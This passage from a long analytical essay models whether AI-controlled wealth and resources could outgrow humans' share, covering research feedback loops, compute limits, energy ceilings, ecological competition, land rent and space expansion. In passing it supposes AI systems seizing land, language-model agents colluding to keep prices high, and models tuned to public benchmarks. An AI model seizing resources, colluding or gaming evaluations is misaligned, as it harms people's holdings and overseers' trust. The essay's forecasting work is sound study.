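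Better algorithms do not create more human researchers, but they do let the same chips run more AI researchers. If AI systems do the research and the amount of compute is fixed, research input grows in proportion to A. Dividing both sides of the equation by A then gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(φ+λ−1)

If φ + λ is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate, and A would become infinite in finite time if nothing else stopped it. If the sum is exactly 1, A grows exponentially. If it is below 1, progress slows even though AI systems are improving themselves. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a machine able to design better machines would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough. The mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that such a machine would "unquestionably" cause one.

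### A slowdown without a floor

Suppose φ + λ = 0.7. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(−0.3), so each tenfold improvement in A halves it. If A starts out growing by 100% a year, its growth rate after t years is

1 / (1 + 0.3t)

which for large t is roughly 3.3/t. Suppose also that AI-controlled resources grow in step with A, that human resources stand still, and that humans start with 99% of all wealth. (This example and the variations on it below are illustrative arithmetic.)

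| Year | A, relative to the start | Growth rate of A | Human share of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 99% |
| 10 | about 100 | 25% | 49% |
| 100 | about 94,000 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | about 180 million | 0.3% | less than 0.0001% |

With the slowdown, the human share takes about 100 years to fall to 0.1%, instead of less than 12. The share still falls toward zero, because the growth gap shrinks like 1/t and its total over time is therefore infinite.

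In this example, the total gap up to any date is the logarithm of A. It stays finite only if A has a ceiling, and the research equation contains no ceiling for any values of φ and λ. Diminishing returns in this form make each improvement require more research effort than the last, but further improvement always remains possible.

The slowdown also depends on the assumption of fixed compute. If AI companies keep adding chips, the growth rate of A doesn't fall to zero but settles at

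λ × growth rate of compute / (1 − φ − λ)

With λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.2, compute growth of 10% a year keeps A growing by about 17% a year indefinitely. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI compute is growing about 3.3-fold a year. They also show that progress can accelerate even if the software loop is too weak to accelerate it alone, because more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. So diminishing returns lead to a 1/t slowdown only if something else, such as a shortage of energy or money, first stops compute from growing.

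### Could humans catch up?

The gap would reverse if human-controlled resources kept growing at a steady rate, however low, while AI growth faded. If human wealth in the example grows by 2% a year, AI growth falls below that rate after about 163 years, when humans hold 0.6% of all wealth. Their share then rises, returning to one half around year 650.

This recovery requires a source of growth that does not slow down and that the AI side cannot use equally well. Few sources meet both conditions. Most growth in income per person comes from better technology, and human research also has diminishing returns. AI systems can also earn interest on investments. A growing population might qualify for a while, but it cannot grow forever on a finite planet. People would also have to keep their property safe for centuries while holding less than 1% of the total.

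More likely, both sides use the same AI technology and slow down together, in which case the gap need not close. If AI-controlled wealth grows by 30% a year and human wealth by 25%, a slowdown that takes 20 points off both rates leaves the gap at 5 points. A slowdown does narrow a gap that comes from different saving rates. Suppose both sides earn a return of 20% a year, and AI systems reinvest all of it while people reinvest three quarters. The gap is 5 points, and it falls to 2 if the return falls to 8%. But some gap remains as long as investments earn a positive return, and machines and land can earn one even when technology hardly improves.

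A slowdown helps humans more if AI systems are ahead because they have better technology. The AI systems then face the difficult discoveries first, while humans can still copy the easy ones. How quickly technology spreads to rivals is a question about competition.

### Can more thinking replace more chips?

AI research needs compute for experiments as well as researchers to design them. With a fixed number of chips, a growing population of AI researchers might have to wait for experiments to finish. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, measure this constraint with the elasticity of substitution between research compute and researchers' work. If the elasticity is above 1, better-designed experiments can make up for a lack of chips, and the condition for acceleration is still φ + λ > 1. If it is below 1, the available compute limits research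 input regardless of the number of AI researchers. Acceleration would then require φ alone to be above 1, in which case a constant number of human researchers could also have caused an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

(Even this bottleneck gives the human share no floor. With constant research input and φ below 1, the growth rate of A still falls only like 1/t.)

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute per employee rose so much as chips became cheaper relative to wages that they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers good substitutes. However, an experiment may be informative only if it is nearly as large as the latest models, and those kept growing. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier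 experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean no substitution.

The data cannot show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it always equalled one third of training compute. If the true fraction was a different constant, the results would change little, but if it changed over time, they could be badly wrong. The second estimate is more vulnerable to this error because it in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Definitions differ, but this implies a ratio of about nine to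 one, very far from the one third that Whitfill and Wu assumed.

### How large are the returns?

Another approach is to estimate how many times A doubles when cumulative research input doubles. This return equals λ/(1−φ), which is above 1 exactly when φ + λ is above 1. Tadepalli collects published estimates, whose central values are 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Most are above 1, but the ranges are wide. Davidson and Houlden's estimate for computer vision, for example, ranges from 0.4 to 3.6.

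Most of this work treats research input as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo the best AI researcher in the world. Tadepalli's own model instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on those tasks. Without enough capability, the tasks left to humans limit overall progress, and without enough efficiency, a fixed stock of compute spreads ever more thinly as AI takes on more tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration requires a return above 1 on both.

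For efficiency, he combines four estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given performance falls. Together they imply about a 2.5-fold improvement a year, while the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first rate by that of the second gives a return of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

He measures capability by the time horizon reported by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that an AI model completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. He infers from the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work people still do. The resulting return is 3.45, but it depends on whether the test tasks resemble real AI research.

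Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns that this figure reflects only the spread of the published evidence he used, not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The speed of efficiency progress matters most. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Estimates of efficiency progress from his four sources range from 0.09 to 1.17 logarithmic units a year. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

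Whether the true return is just above or just below 1 matters little for the human share. At φ + λ = 0.97, a tenfold improvement in A lowers its growth rate by only 7%, so the growth gap would look nearly constant for a very long time. Diminishing returns meaningfully protect the human share only if φ + λ is well below 1, and the published estimates do not establish that it is.

If AI progress does accelerate, the acceleration may be short. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimates about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A version on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that the model is a back-of-the-envelope calculation and that its authors "don't put much faith in the specific numbers". A short burst can still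 cause a lasting fall in the human share, because the share depends only on the total gap in growth.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback loop is today. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and multiply three quantities:

- the return to research, which they put at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research input both roughly tripled each year
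- the percentage by which one more index point raises research effort
- the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), which they put at 6.5

The product must exceed 1 for progress to sustain its own acceleration, so each index point must raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. The estimate of the actual figure comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude, the company's AI model, made them about four times as productive. The models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the measured benefit was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold.

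The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high, which strengthens the conclusion. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers. If the entire gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to be rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

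Estimates also differ on how much a fourfold gain in engineers' productivity would speed up overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observes, or about 40-fold, but guesses that speeding up the staff's work about fivefold would be enough. On that view, a true fourfold gain would bring Anthropic close to twice its former pace.

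When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, its formal assessment was that the model was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers and did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. Two months later, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. It at least collaborates closely with people in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work is fully autonomous.

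These two findings are compatible. If AI made 26% of the work instantaneous and did nothing for the rest, the whole would go only about 35% faster, and less if experiments have to wait for chips. Claude presumably speeds up some of the shared work too, so the gain could exceed 35%, but a large share of AI-led work doesn't by itself imply that progress doubles. Outsiders also cannot check the index. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic sorted its work into 378 categories and weighted them by staff time, but published only the totals, not the list of tasks or the individual ratings.

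Independent evidence is thinner. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The speed-up coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more use of reinforcement learning. It began almost a year before the coding agents whose effect Cunningham and colleagues try to measure, so human researchers probably produced most of it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report that tested six models on its own staff's work. It says that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models that lead its capabilities index.

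### From better algorithms to more resources

Faster AI research widens the growth gap only if it also helps AI systems acquire resources faster. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, and progress is easiest where a program can check the answer, as in software and mathematics. AI systems could therefore get rapidly better at improving AI without getting much better at running a factory or negotiating a contract, in which case the wealth they control might not grow any faster.

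So far, AI has had little effect on most companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. AI companies' revenue has meanwhile roughly tripled each year, but outside investors still fund most of their spending.

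## What finite resources do to the shares

Land, sunlight and minerals come in fixed amounts, so an economy that keeps growing eventually uses all it can get. This state, called saturation, would end growth for both AI systems and humans, whereas diminishing returns can slow research for centuries without ever stopping it. Humans could end up with nine tenths of a resource or a thousandth of it, depending on how much was unclaimed at the start and whether they can keep what they hold afterwards.

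### Speed limits and ceilings

Most current shortages limit how fast AI can grow, not how large it can become. The Critical Post's *Planet-Wide Bottlenecks* reports Elon Musk's view that chip production is rising much faster than electricity supply, especially outside China. It also lists turbines, transformers, memory chips and permits among the things data centres need. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) mentions substantial order backlogs for next-generation processors. Companies spend heavily to overcome such shortages. According to the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025), Microsoft, Amazon and Google have each signed multibillion-dollar contracts for power. Microsoft has also looked into small nuclear reactors and mothballed plants, and Google is backing advanced geothermal energy.

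Automation could loosen these limits further. The world's robot stock last doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in a rough research note called *The Industrial Explosion*, estimate that it could double in about a year with today's physical technology once AI can run factories and robots without human workers. One of their methods starts from American manufacturing, where the value added each year is about half the value of the buildings and machines. At that rate, factories that made only more factories would double in about two years, and better management by AI could shorten that. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also uses data on American industry and arrives at roughly one doubling a year.

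A ceiling limits the total no matter how fast the economy approaches it. Davidson and Hadshar put the sunlight that reaches Earth at 2 × 10^17 watts. That is about 10,000 times humanity's present energy use, which Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* puts at about 2 × 10^13 watts. If energy use keeps growing tenfold per century, as Energy Central assumes, it will match the sunlight in 400 years. If it doubled every year, it would take about 13 years.

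Nuclear fusion would not raise this ceiling much, because Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Zhu and Zhu point out that solar and wind power redirect heat that arrives anyway, while fossil and nuclear power add new heat. Solar power does add some heat, because dark panels absorb light that pale ground would have reflected. Davidson and Hadshar expect Earth to become uninhabitable if it produces significantly more energy than it receives from the Sun. But machines might still operate on a planet too hot for people, so the heat limit is firm only as long as someone with enough power wants Earth to stay habitable.

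Raw materials are probably a looser constraint than energy. Davidson and Hadshar note that the human body is a capable physical worker made mostly of abundant elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. It runs on about 100 watts. If 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth powered robots as efficient as the body, the planet could support 10^14 of them, or about 12,500 for every person alive.

That number also limits how far labour's share of income can fall. In Restrepo's model, the share goes to zero because compute grows without limit. If the number of robots stopped growing at 10^14, and each earned as much as a person, human workers would still receive about 0.008% of what people and robots together earn.

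A ceiling on energy does not immediately limit wealth, because people and machines can learn to get more value out of each unit of energy. In computing, these gains are limited by Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Zhu and Zhu note that real computers still use orders of magnitude more energy than this minimum, so efficiency could keep improving long after energy use stops growing. The following calculations therefore concern shares of a physical resource, such as usable energy, and not shares of all wealth.

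### Where the shares freeze

Suppose that both sides grow by claiming energy that nobody uses yet, and that both slow down in the same proportion as it runs out. When humans grow at half their original rate, AI systems also grow at half of theirs. Suppose also that everyone keeps what they already hold. If AI-controlled energy always grows m times as fast as human-controlled energy, then

AI growth factor = (human growth factor)^m

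Let humans start with 99 units and AI systems with 1, and let AI grow twice as fast, so m = 2. By the time human holdings have grown x-fold, AI holdings have grown x²-fold. If the total can grow G-fold, growth ends when

99x + x² = 100 × G

With room for tenfold growth, human holdings grow about 9.2-fold, and humans end with 915 of the 1,000 units, or about 91%. With room for millionfold growth, human holdings grow almost 10,000-fold, but AI holdings grow 99-million-fold, leaving humans with about 1%. In both cases, growth then stops and the shares stay constant.

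| How far total energy use can grow | Final human share if AI grows 1.1 times as fast | 2 times as fast | 5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 99% | 91% | 36% |
| 10,000-fold (all sunlight that reaches Earth) | 98% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 96% | 1% | 0.004% |
| 20-trillion-fold (the whole output of the Sun) | 83% | 0.0002% | about 0 |

(The starting shares and growth rates are invented for illustration.)

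The equation does not include time, so if every permit took twice as long and delayed both sides equally, the economy would reach the same final shares later. The end date mattered in the earlier example of a 5% gap only because growth rates were fixed, so a later date allowed more growth.

A speed limit changes the final shares only if it slows one side more than the other while there is still energy to claim. Today's shortages of advanced chips and new grid connections may well do this, because data centres depend on them more than most human activities do. Suppose AI's energy use grows only 1.1 times as fast as humans' during the first tenfold expansion, then twice as fast until the two together use 10,000 times as much energy as today. Humans then end with about 24% of the energy, compared with 9% if AI had grown twice as fast throughout.

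Saturation thus passes the finite-total test, but the floor it sets can be very low. If AI systems have twice the growth rate and energy use can expand to all the sunlight on Earth, their share of energy use rises from 1% to 91% before the limit stops the shift.

### When resources keep changing hands

The frozen shares depend on secure holdings. If either side can lose land or energy to the other, the shares can keep moving after total growth has stopped. Ecologists have studied a similar problem since the 1920s, when Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently developed equations for populations that affect each other's growth. The version for two competitors, applied to human holdings H and AI holdings A, is

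growth rate of H = g_H × (1 − (H + a × A)/K_H)

growth rate of A = g_A × (1 − (A + b × H)/K_A)

Here g_H and g_A are the growth rates when resources are plentiful, and K_H and K_A are the levels each side would reach without the other. The coefficient a is how much of the room for human holdings one unit of AI holdings takes up, and b is how much of the room for AI holdings one unit of human holdings takes up.

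When both sides need exactly the same resource and use it equally well, a and b equal 1 and K_H equals K_A. Both then slow down in the same proportion and stop together, at whatever split they have reached. Frozen shares are a fragile special case of these equations. If the same resource can support slightly more on the AI side, so that K_A is larger than K_H, AI systems continue to expand after human growth stops. Their expansion pushes the total above K_H, so human growth turns negative and the human share falls to zero. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion.

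Efficiency determines which economy remains in the long run, regardless of the growth rates g_H and g_A. The growth rates only determine which economy claims more resources while some are still unclaimed. A fast-growing AI economy that used energy wastefully could therefore claim most of the energy at first and later lose it to humans.

Exclusion can take a long time. If human holdings would grow by 5% a year with plentiful resources, and K_A is 1% larger than K_H, human holdings shrink by at most 0.05% a year and take at least about 1,400 years to halve. Halving could take as little as 140 years if K_A is 10% larger, and as little as 14 years if it is twice as large.

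The ecologist David Tilman found a simpler way to predict the winner, using each species' R*, the lowest level of a resource at which it can maintain its numbers. The species with the lowest R* keeps growing until it has reduced the resource to that level, at which all the others decline. In a market, the equivalent of R* is the highest price a user can pay and still cover its costs. Suppose a farmer can pay at most $500 a year for a hectare of land, while the operator of a solar-powered data centre can pay $5,000. As operators expand, they bid up the rent until farming is no longer profitable, even if the total land in use stays constant.

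AI may not be the more efficient user of energy today. Zhu and Zhu compare the human brain, which needs about 20 watts, with a single graphics processor, which draws over 1,000 and still falls short of human reasoning in general. But people use energy for much more than thinking, and the world's 20 terawatts of energy use, divided among eight billion people, comes to about 2,500 watts each. People also need food, and crops turn roughly 1% or less of the sunlight that falls on them into food energy, while ordinary solar panels turn about a fifth into electricity. Machines can therefore already collect far more energy per hectare of sunlit land, and chips are still improving.

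### Conditions for coexistence

According to the same equations, both sides survive if each could still grow from a small remnant after the other had filled all the available room. This requires

K_H > a × K_A and K_A > b × K_H

If neither inequality holds, the side with the larger head start wins, which would favour humans if competition began while they still held nearly everything.

Competitors usually coexist because they rely on different resources, which makes a and b small. Tilman tested this in the 1970s with two species of freshwater algae, one better at growing on scarce phosphate and the other on scarce silicate. The two coexisted when each ran short of a different nutrient. When both ran short of the same one, the species that needed less of it displaced the other.

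People need food, fresh water and a mild climate, and computers don't need these in the same way. But farms and solar panels compete for sunlit land, and cities and data centres compete for electricity. Even a small overlap matters if the AI economy is large enough. Suppose human holdings would reach 100 units without AI, and AI holdings would reach 1,000 without humans. Humans then survive only if each unit of AI holdings takes up less than a tenth as much of the resources humans depend on as a unit of human holdings does. If it takes up a fifth as much, humans end with nothing. If it takes up a twentieth as much, and human holdings have the same effect on AI's resources, humans keep about 50 units, which is half of what they would have alone and 5% of the total.

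Places that a competitor cannot enter also allow coexistence, as islands without rats do for ground-nesting birds. A law that reserved farmland or a fixed amount of electricity for human use would create such a refuge as long as someone enforced it.

An important weakness of the analogy is that algae cannot own a lake and charge other algae for phosphate. Competitive exclusion predicts who will *use* a resource, but in an economy someone else can own it. A farmer who rents land loses it to the data centre, but one who owns it can stop farming and collect ten times the income.

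### Who collects the rent?

Income from fossil fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture made up less than 5% of world income in the World Bank data used by Eden and Kuruc (2024) in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*. That share showed no trend over the past half century, although the world's population doubled. Eden and Kuruc consider this strong evidence that the share will not rise substantially in the long run.

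But their conclusion is about human populations of roughly the size the world has already seen, and a world with 12,500 robots per person is far outside that range. Trammell and Patel cite the same 5% in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They presume the share will rise to 100% as the world approaches technological maturity and fills up with solar panels and robot factories, though it may stay low for a long time.

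Both expectations can follow from the CES formula, depending on how easily machines and labour can replace natural resources. Suppose the supply of land and energy stays fixed while everything else grows 1,000-fold. The share of natural resources then rises from 5% to only about 10% if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.9, but to 98% if σ is 0.5. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, income goes to physical capital because it is the essential input that grows most slowly. By the same principle, income would go to land and energy once a lack of either stops people and AI systems from building more machines.

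A rise in the share of income earned by natural resources could reverse the decline in the human share. Suppose humans own 99% of natural resources but only 1% of everything else. When natural resources earn 5% of all income, humans receive about 6% of it. If natural resources come to earn 90%, humans receive about 89%. AI systems could then do nearly all the work and still pay most of what they earn to the humans who own natural resources. None of the other market forces discussed so far can raise the human share this much once AI dominates production.

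Few people would be such landlords, though. According to Trammell and Patel, real estate makes up about half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but most of a house's value comes from the building or from being close to other people. The price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which may be more useful to an economy of solar panels and robot factories. A country's resources also don't always belong to its inhabitants, and foreigners own about half of South Africa's.

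The type of resource also matters. Eden and Kuruc assume that in the long run the world uses up its fossil fuels, so an oil field provides income only until it is empty. Farmland and sunlight do not run out with use, so their owners could collect rent indefinitely.

### How human owners could lose their land

The simplest way for humans to lose their land is to sell it. The danger is greatest early on, when natural resources still earn 5% of income and land is cheap compared with what it might earn later. A patient buyer who foresees the rise in rents can offer more than the land seems worth to its owner, and AI systems may be better than humans at foreseeing it. A seller who reinvests the money at a good return need not lose any wealth, but one who spends it gives up the income permanently. Trammell and Patel expect that in a fully automated economy, a family that spent its fortune could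 hardly ever rebuild it, because it could no longer earn the money back through wages. Even if humans sold only 1% of their remaining land each year to pay for consumption, they would have half left after 69 years and less than 1% after 500.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) raises a similar possibility for countries, that American companies with an AI lead could gradually buy up most of the world's physical capital, but leaves open whether this could happen. Secure property rights would not prevent it, because the companies could buy the capital legally.

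Debt can have the same result even if the owner never decides to sell. Interest rates are likely to be high in a fast-growing economy. Suppose an owner borrows a tenth of the land's value at 30% annual interest and makes no payments, while the land gains 20% a year. After about 29 years the debt exceeds the value of the land, even though the land is worth almost 200 times its original value. An owner who paid the interest out of rent would avoid this, as long as the rent came in reliably.

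Leasing is safer, but it separates income from control. If humans own land and rent it to AI systems, the AI systems control it in the wider sense, so the human share of income could be close to 100% while the human share of controlled land is close to zero. Whether this is a good outcome depends on whether the owners can end the leases and what they could do with the land if they did.

The last possibility is seizure, by AI systems or by a government that depends on them. As long as natural resources earn 5% of income, anyone who took all of them would gain little compared with the cost of a conflict. If they earned nearly everything, landowners would do little of the work and hold nearly all the wealth, which would make them an attractive target. The temptation to ignore property rights, and so the need for someone to enforce them, would be strongest just when those rights were worth most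 to humans. (Governments could also tax land and resources heavily, and that would help or hurt humans depending on who received the revenue.)

Rent from land could thus put a floor, potentially a high one, under the human share of income. For this to happen, natural resources must become scarce before humans have sold or mortgaged most of them. If AI systems earn high returns for decades while land is still cheap, they may own most of it by the time its rent matters.

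### Expansion into space

All of this assumes that growth ends on Earth. As Forethought notes, less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. Capturing the rest would take a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Energy use could then grow about 20-trillion-fold from today's level, and the human share in the example with twofold AI growth would stop falling at 0.0002% instead of 9%. If humans kept all the sunlight that reaches Earth and AI systems took the rest, humans would have less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, but no less energy than they have now.

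The new ceiling is higher but still finite. Vinding's *The future of growth* cites a calculation by Murphy that energy use growing by 2.3% a year would match the Sun's entire output within 1,350 years and that of all the stars in our galaxy within 2,500. If energy use doubled every year, it would match the Sun's output in about 44 years.

Practical constraints also limit how fast computing can expand into space. Zhu and Zhu note that a vacuum insulates well, so computers in orbit can lose heat only by radiation, and large clusters would need cooling fins that cover several square kilometres. Rocket launches also release heat on Earth, which a data centre in orbit would have to make up for over its lifetime. But these are engineering problems, and some authors expect expansion to begin soon. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* describes work by Stuart Armstrong and Anders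 Sandberg, who combined a published design for self-replicating probes with a procedure for taking planets apart. They argued that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to settle the entire reachable universe.

Who gets these resources depends partly on whether a small lead is enough to take nearly all of them. A reader commenting on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* thinks that whoever starts a Dyson swarm first has a high chance of a decisive advantage, and that this is probably only 10 to 35 years away. Forethought considers it a key uncertainty whether a country with 60% of world output could seize more than 90% of the solar system's resources. If it couldn't, expanding into space would let a leader lock in its dominance but not create it. The same reasoning applies to humans and AI systems. If ownership of space follows ownership on Earth, and humans still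 own most of the machines that go there, expansion need not reduce their share.

Beyond the solar system, the speed of light slows growth. The volume settlers can reach grows at most with the cube of the time since they set out, so after t years the resources in it can grow at a rate of at most about 3/t a year. If AI systems settled the frontier while humans stayed at home, the gap in growth rates would shrink in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to stop the human share from falling. Each time t doubled, the ratio of human to AI resources would fall to an eighth of its previous value, until the settlers reached the edge of the reachable universe.

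Space could nevertheless make a small human holding safer, since AI systems that could use the rest of the solar system would have less reason to compete for land on Earth. In Lotka–Volterra terms, the two sides would rely on different resources, except for sunlight. A swarm that captured all of the Sun's output would leave Earth dark unless its builders left a gap, which would reduce the energy they collected by less than a billionth.

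## Competition among AI systems

Rival companies and governments build AI systems, so the systems that might one day claim land, energy or the solar system would probably not act as a single group. Competition among them strongly affects whether one system comes to dominate the others, but has much less effect on whether AI systems as a whole outgrow humans. Even if the systems kept each other in check, their combined share could still grow at humans' expense.

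Suppose humans hold half of all wealth and ten equally large AI systems hold the rest. If the growth gap is 5% a year, then after a century each AI system has about 10% of all wealth and none dominates, but humans have only 0.7%. Similarly, competition among carmakers sped up the replacement of horses by making cars cheaper.

Competition among AI systems can help humans if it passes gains on to them, makes them useful as allies, or uses up resources that the systems would otherwise invest. It can also hurt humans by favouring the systems that grow fastest.

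### Who gains when AI gets cheaper

When rivals can copy an invention, they undercut each other until most of the benefit goes to buyers. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in American business kept about 2.2% of the gains from their innovations between 1948 and 2001. In his model, they start with about 7% of the gains, and their share shrinks by about 20% a year as competitors catch up. If AI systems also kept 2.2% of the gains from AI and people received the rest, the human share of those gains would stay near 98% however fast AI improved.

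The price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens (words or parts of words) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, according to Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. This drop does not by itself prove strong competition, because better chips and algorithms cut costs, and even a monopolist lowers its price when its costs fall. In the simplest textbook case, with a straight demand curve, a monopolist passes on half of the saving, while competing firms pass on all of it.

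Epoch AI measured how quickly open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, catch up with leading models. For each day from January to late May 2026, it compared the best open model with earlier record-holders on its capabilities index. The open models lagged by four months on average, or six months if they had to score strictly higher than the older model rather than just be statistically hard to tell apart from it. The average lag was three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so open models have lost a little ground.

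Open models probably lag further behind than public benchmarks indicate. They tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones, and leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks indicate, though the open models' private scores may be lower partly because outside hosting services run them badly. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months.

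A year is a short lead in most industries, but a lead is worth more when growth is faster. If AI output grows by 10% a year, a company four months ahead produces about 3% more than its rival. If output doubles every four months, the company produces twice as much. Users of a free AI model also need chips to run it. In the economic model of Growiec and colleagues, the income from abundant AI software goes to the owners of hardware, and competition among software developers would only make this happen sooner.

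Meanwhile, the leading developers' revenue has grown very quickly. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annual recurring revenue. This is compatible with Nordhaus, because revenue is not profit and 2% of an enormous gain is still a lot of money. Cloutier and colleagues also date the breakthrough of open models to the summer of 2026, so Anthropic built most of that revenue before it had to compete with them. A better test of Nordhaus will be whether Anthropic can keep its prices up against these models.

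### When the buyers are also AI systems

Nordhaus studied an economy in which every buyer was a person or a company that people ran. If one AI system sells to another, a lower price moves money from one AI system to the other and people gain nothing. Let k be the fraction of the gains that the selling systems keep, and u the fraction of their output that people buy. Then, leaving aside who owns the systems,

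human share of the gains = u × (1 − k)

When k is 2.2%, people receive 88% of the gains if they buy 90% of the output, but only about 1% if they buy 1% of it. Weak competition reduces their share less than this drop in purchases does. If k rose to 50% and people still bought 90% of the output, they would receive 45% of the gains.

People can only buy what they can afford, so u depends on how rich they already are. If people do 30% of all spending, they get at most 30% of the benefit from lower prices, even under perfect competition. Price competition can therefore slow or stop the decline in the human share, but can do little to reverse it. As with wages, cheaper goods add to human wealth only if people invest what they save.

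AI agents may also buy on behalf of people, who then gain only if their agents shop well. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents, all run by language models. Each customer agent had a request, such as particular Mexican dishes at a restaurant with live music, or a set of jobs for a building contractor. The agent could search, message businesses, receive offers and pay. A purchase was worth twice the average price of the items if it met every requirement and nothing otherwise, and the customer's gain was this value minus the price paid.

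When the search tool gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, the best models came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. They did worse with a realistic search tool, though most of them still did better than choosing the cheapest business with the right items on its menu. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from three to a hundred, customers' gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from.

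The agents also strongly tended to accept the first offer. Depending on the model and the market, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time, and they rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10- to 30-fold, although for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market it was only 4.5-fold. A business in such a market gains more from replying faster than from cutting prices or improving quality. Human sellers would also do badly, because a contractor who takes an hour to reply loses to an agent that takes a second, even if the contractor's offer is better.

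These results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, in a market where no participant learned from experience. A platform could probably fix much of the problem by holding back offers until several had arrived. Collusion may be harder to fix. Bansal and colleagues cite experiments in which pairs of language-model agents colluded. Sellers that learned to keep prices high together would raise k even in a market with many competitors.

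### Selection for faster growth

If AI systems grow at different rates, the faster ones come to hold more and more of the total, which pulls up the average. Suppose system i holds a fraction p_i of all AI-controlled resources and grows at a constant rate r_i, and let r be the average growth rate, weighted by resources. The fraction p_i then grows at the rate r_i − r, because a system gains ground only if it grows faster than average. Adding up the effects of these shifts on the average gives

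yearly rise in r = sum of p_i × (r_i − r)²

The right-hand side is the variance of the growth rates, so the average growth rate rises whenever those rates differ, even if no individual system speeds up. Biologists know this result as a version of Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem.

Take two AI groups of equal size, one growing at 10% a year and the other at 30%. The average is 20%, and the variance is 0.1², or 0.01, so the average at first rises by one percentage point a year. Now add humans, who start with 99% of all wealth and always grow at 20%. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

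| Year | Faster group's share of AI resources | Average AI growth | Human share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
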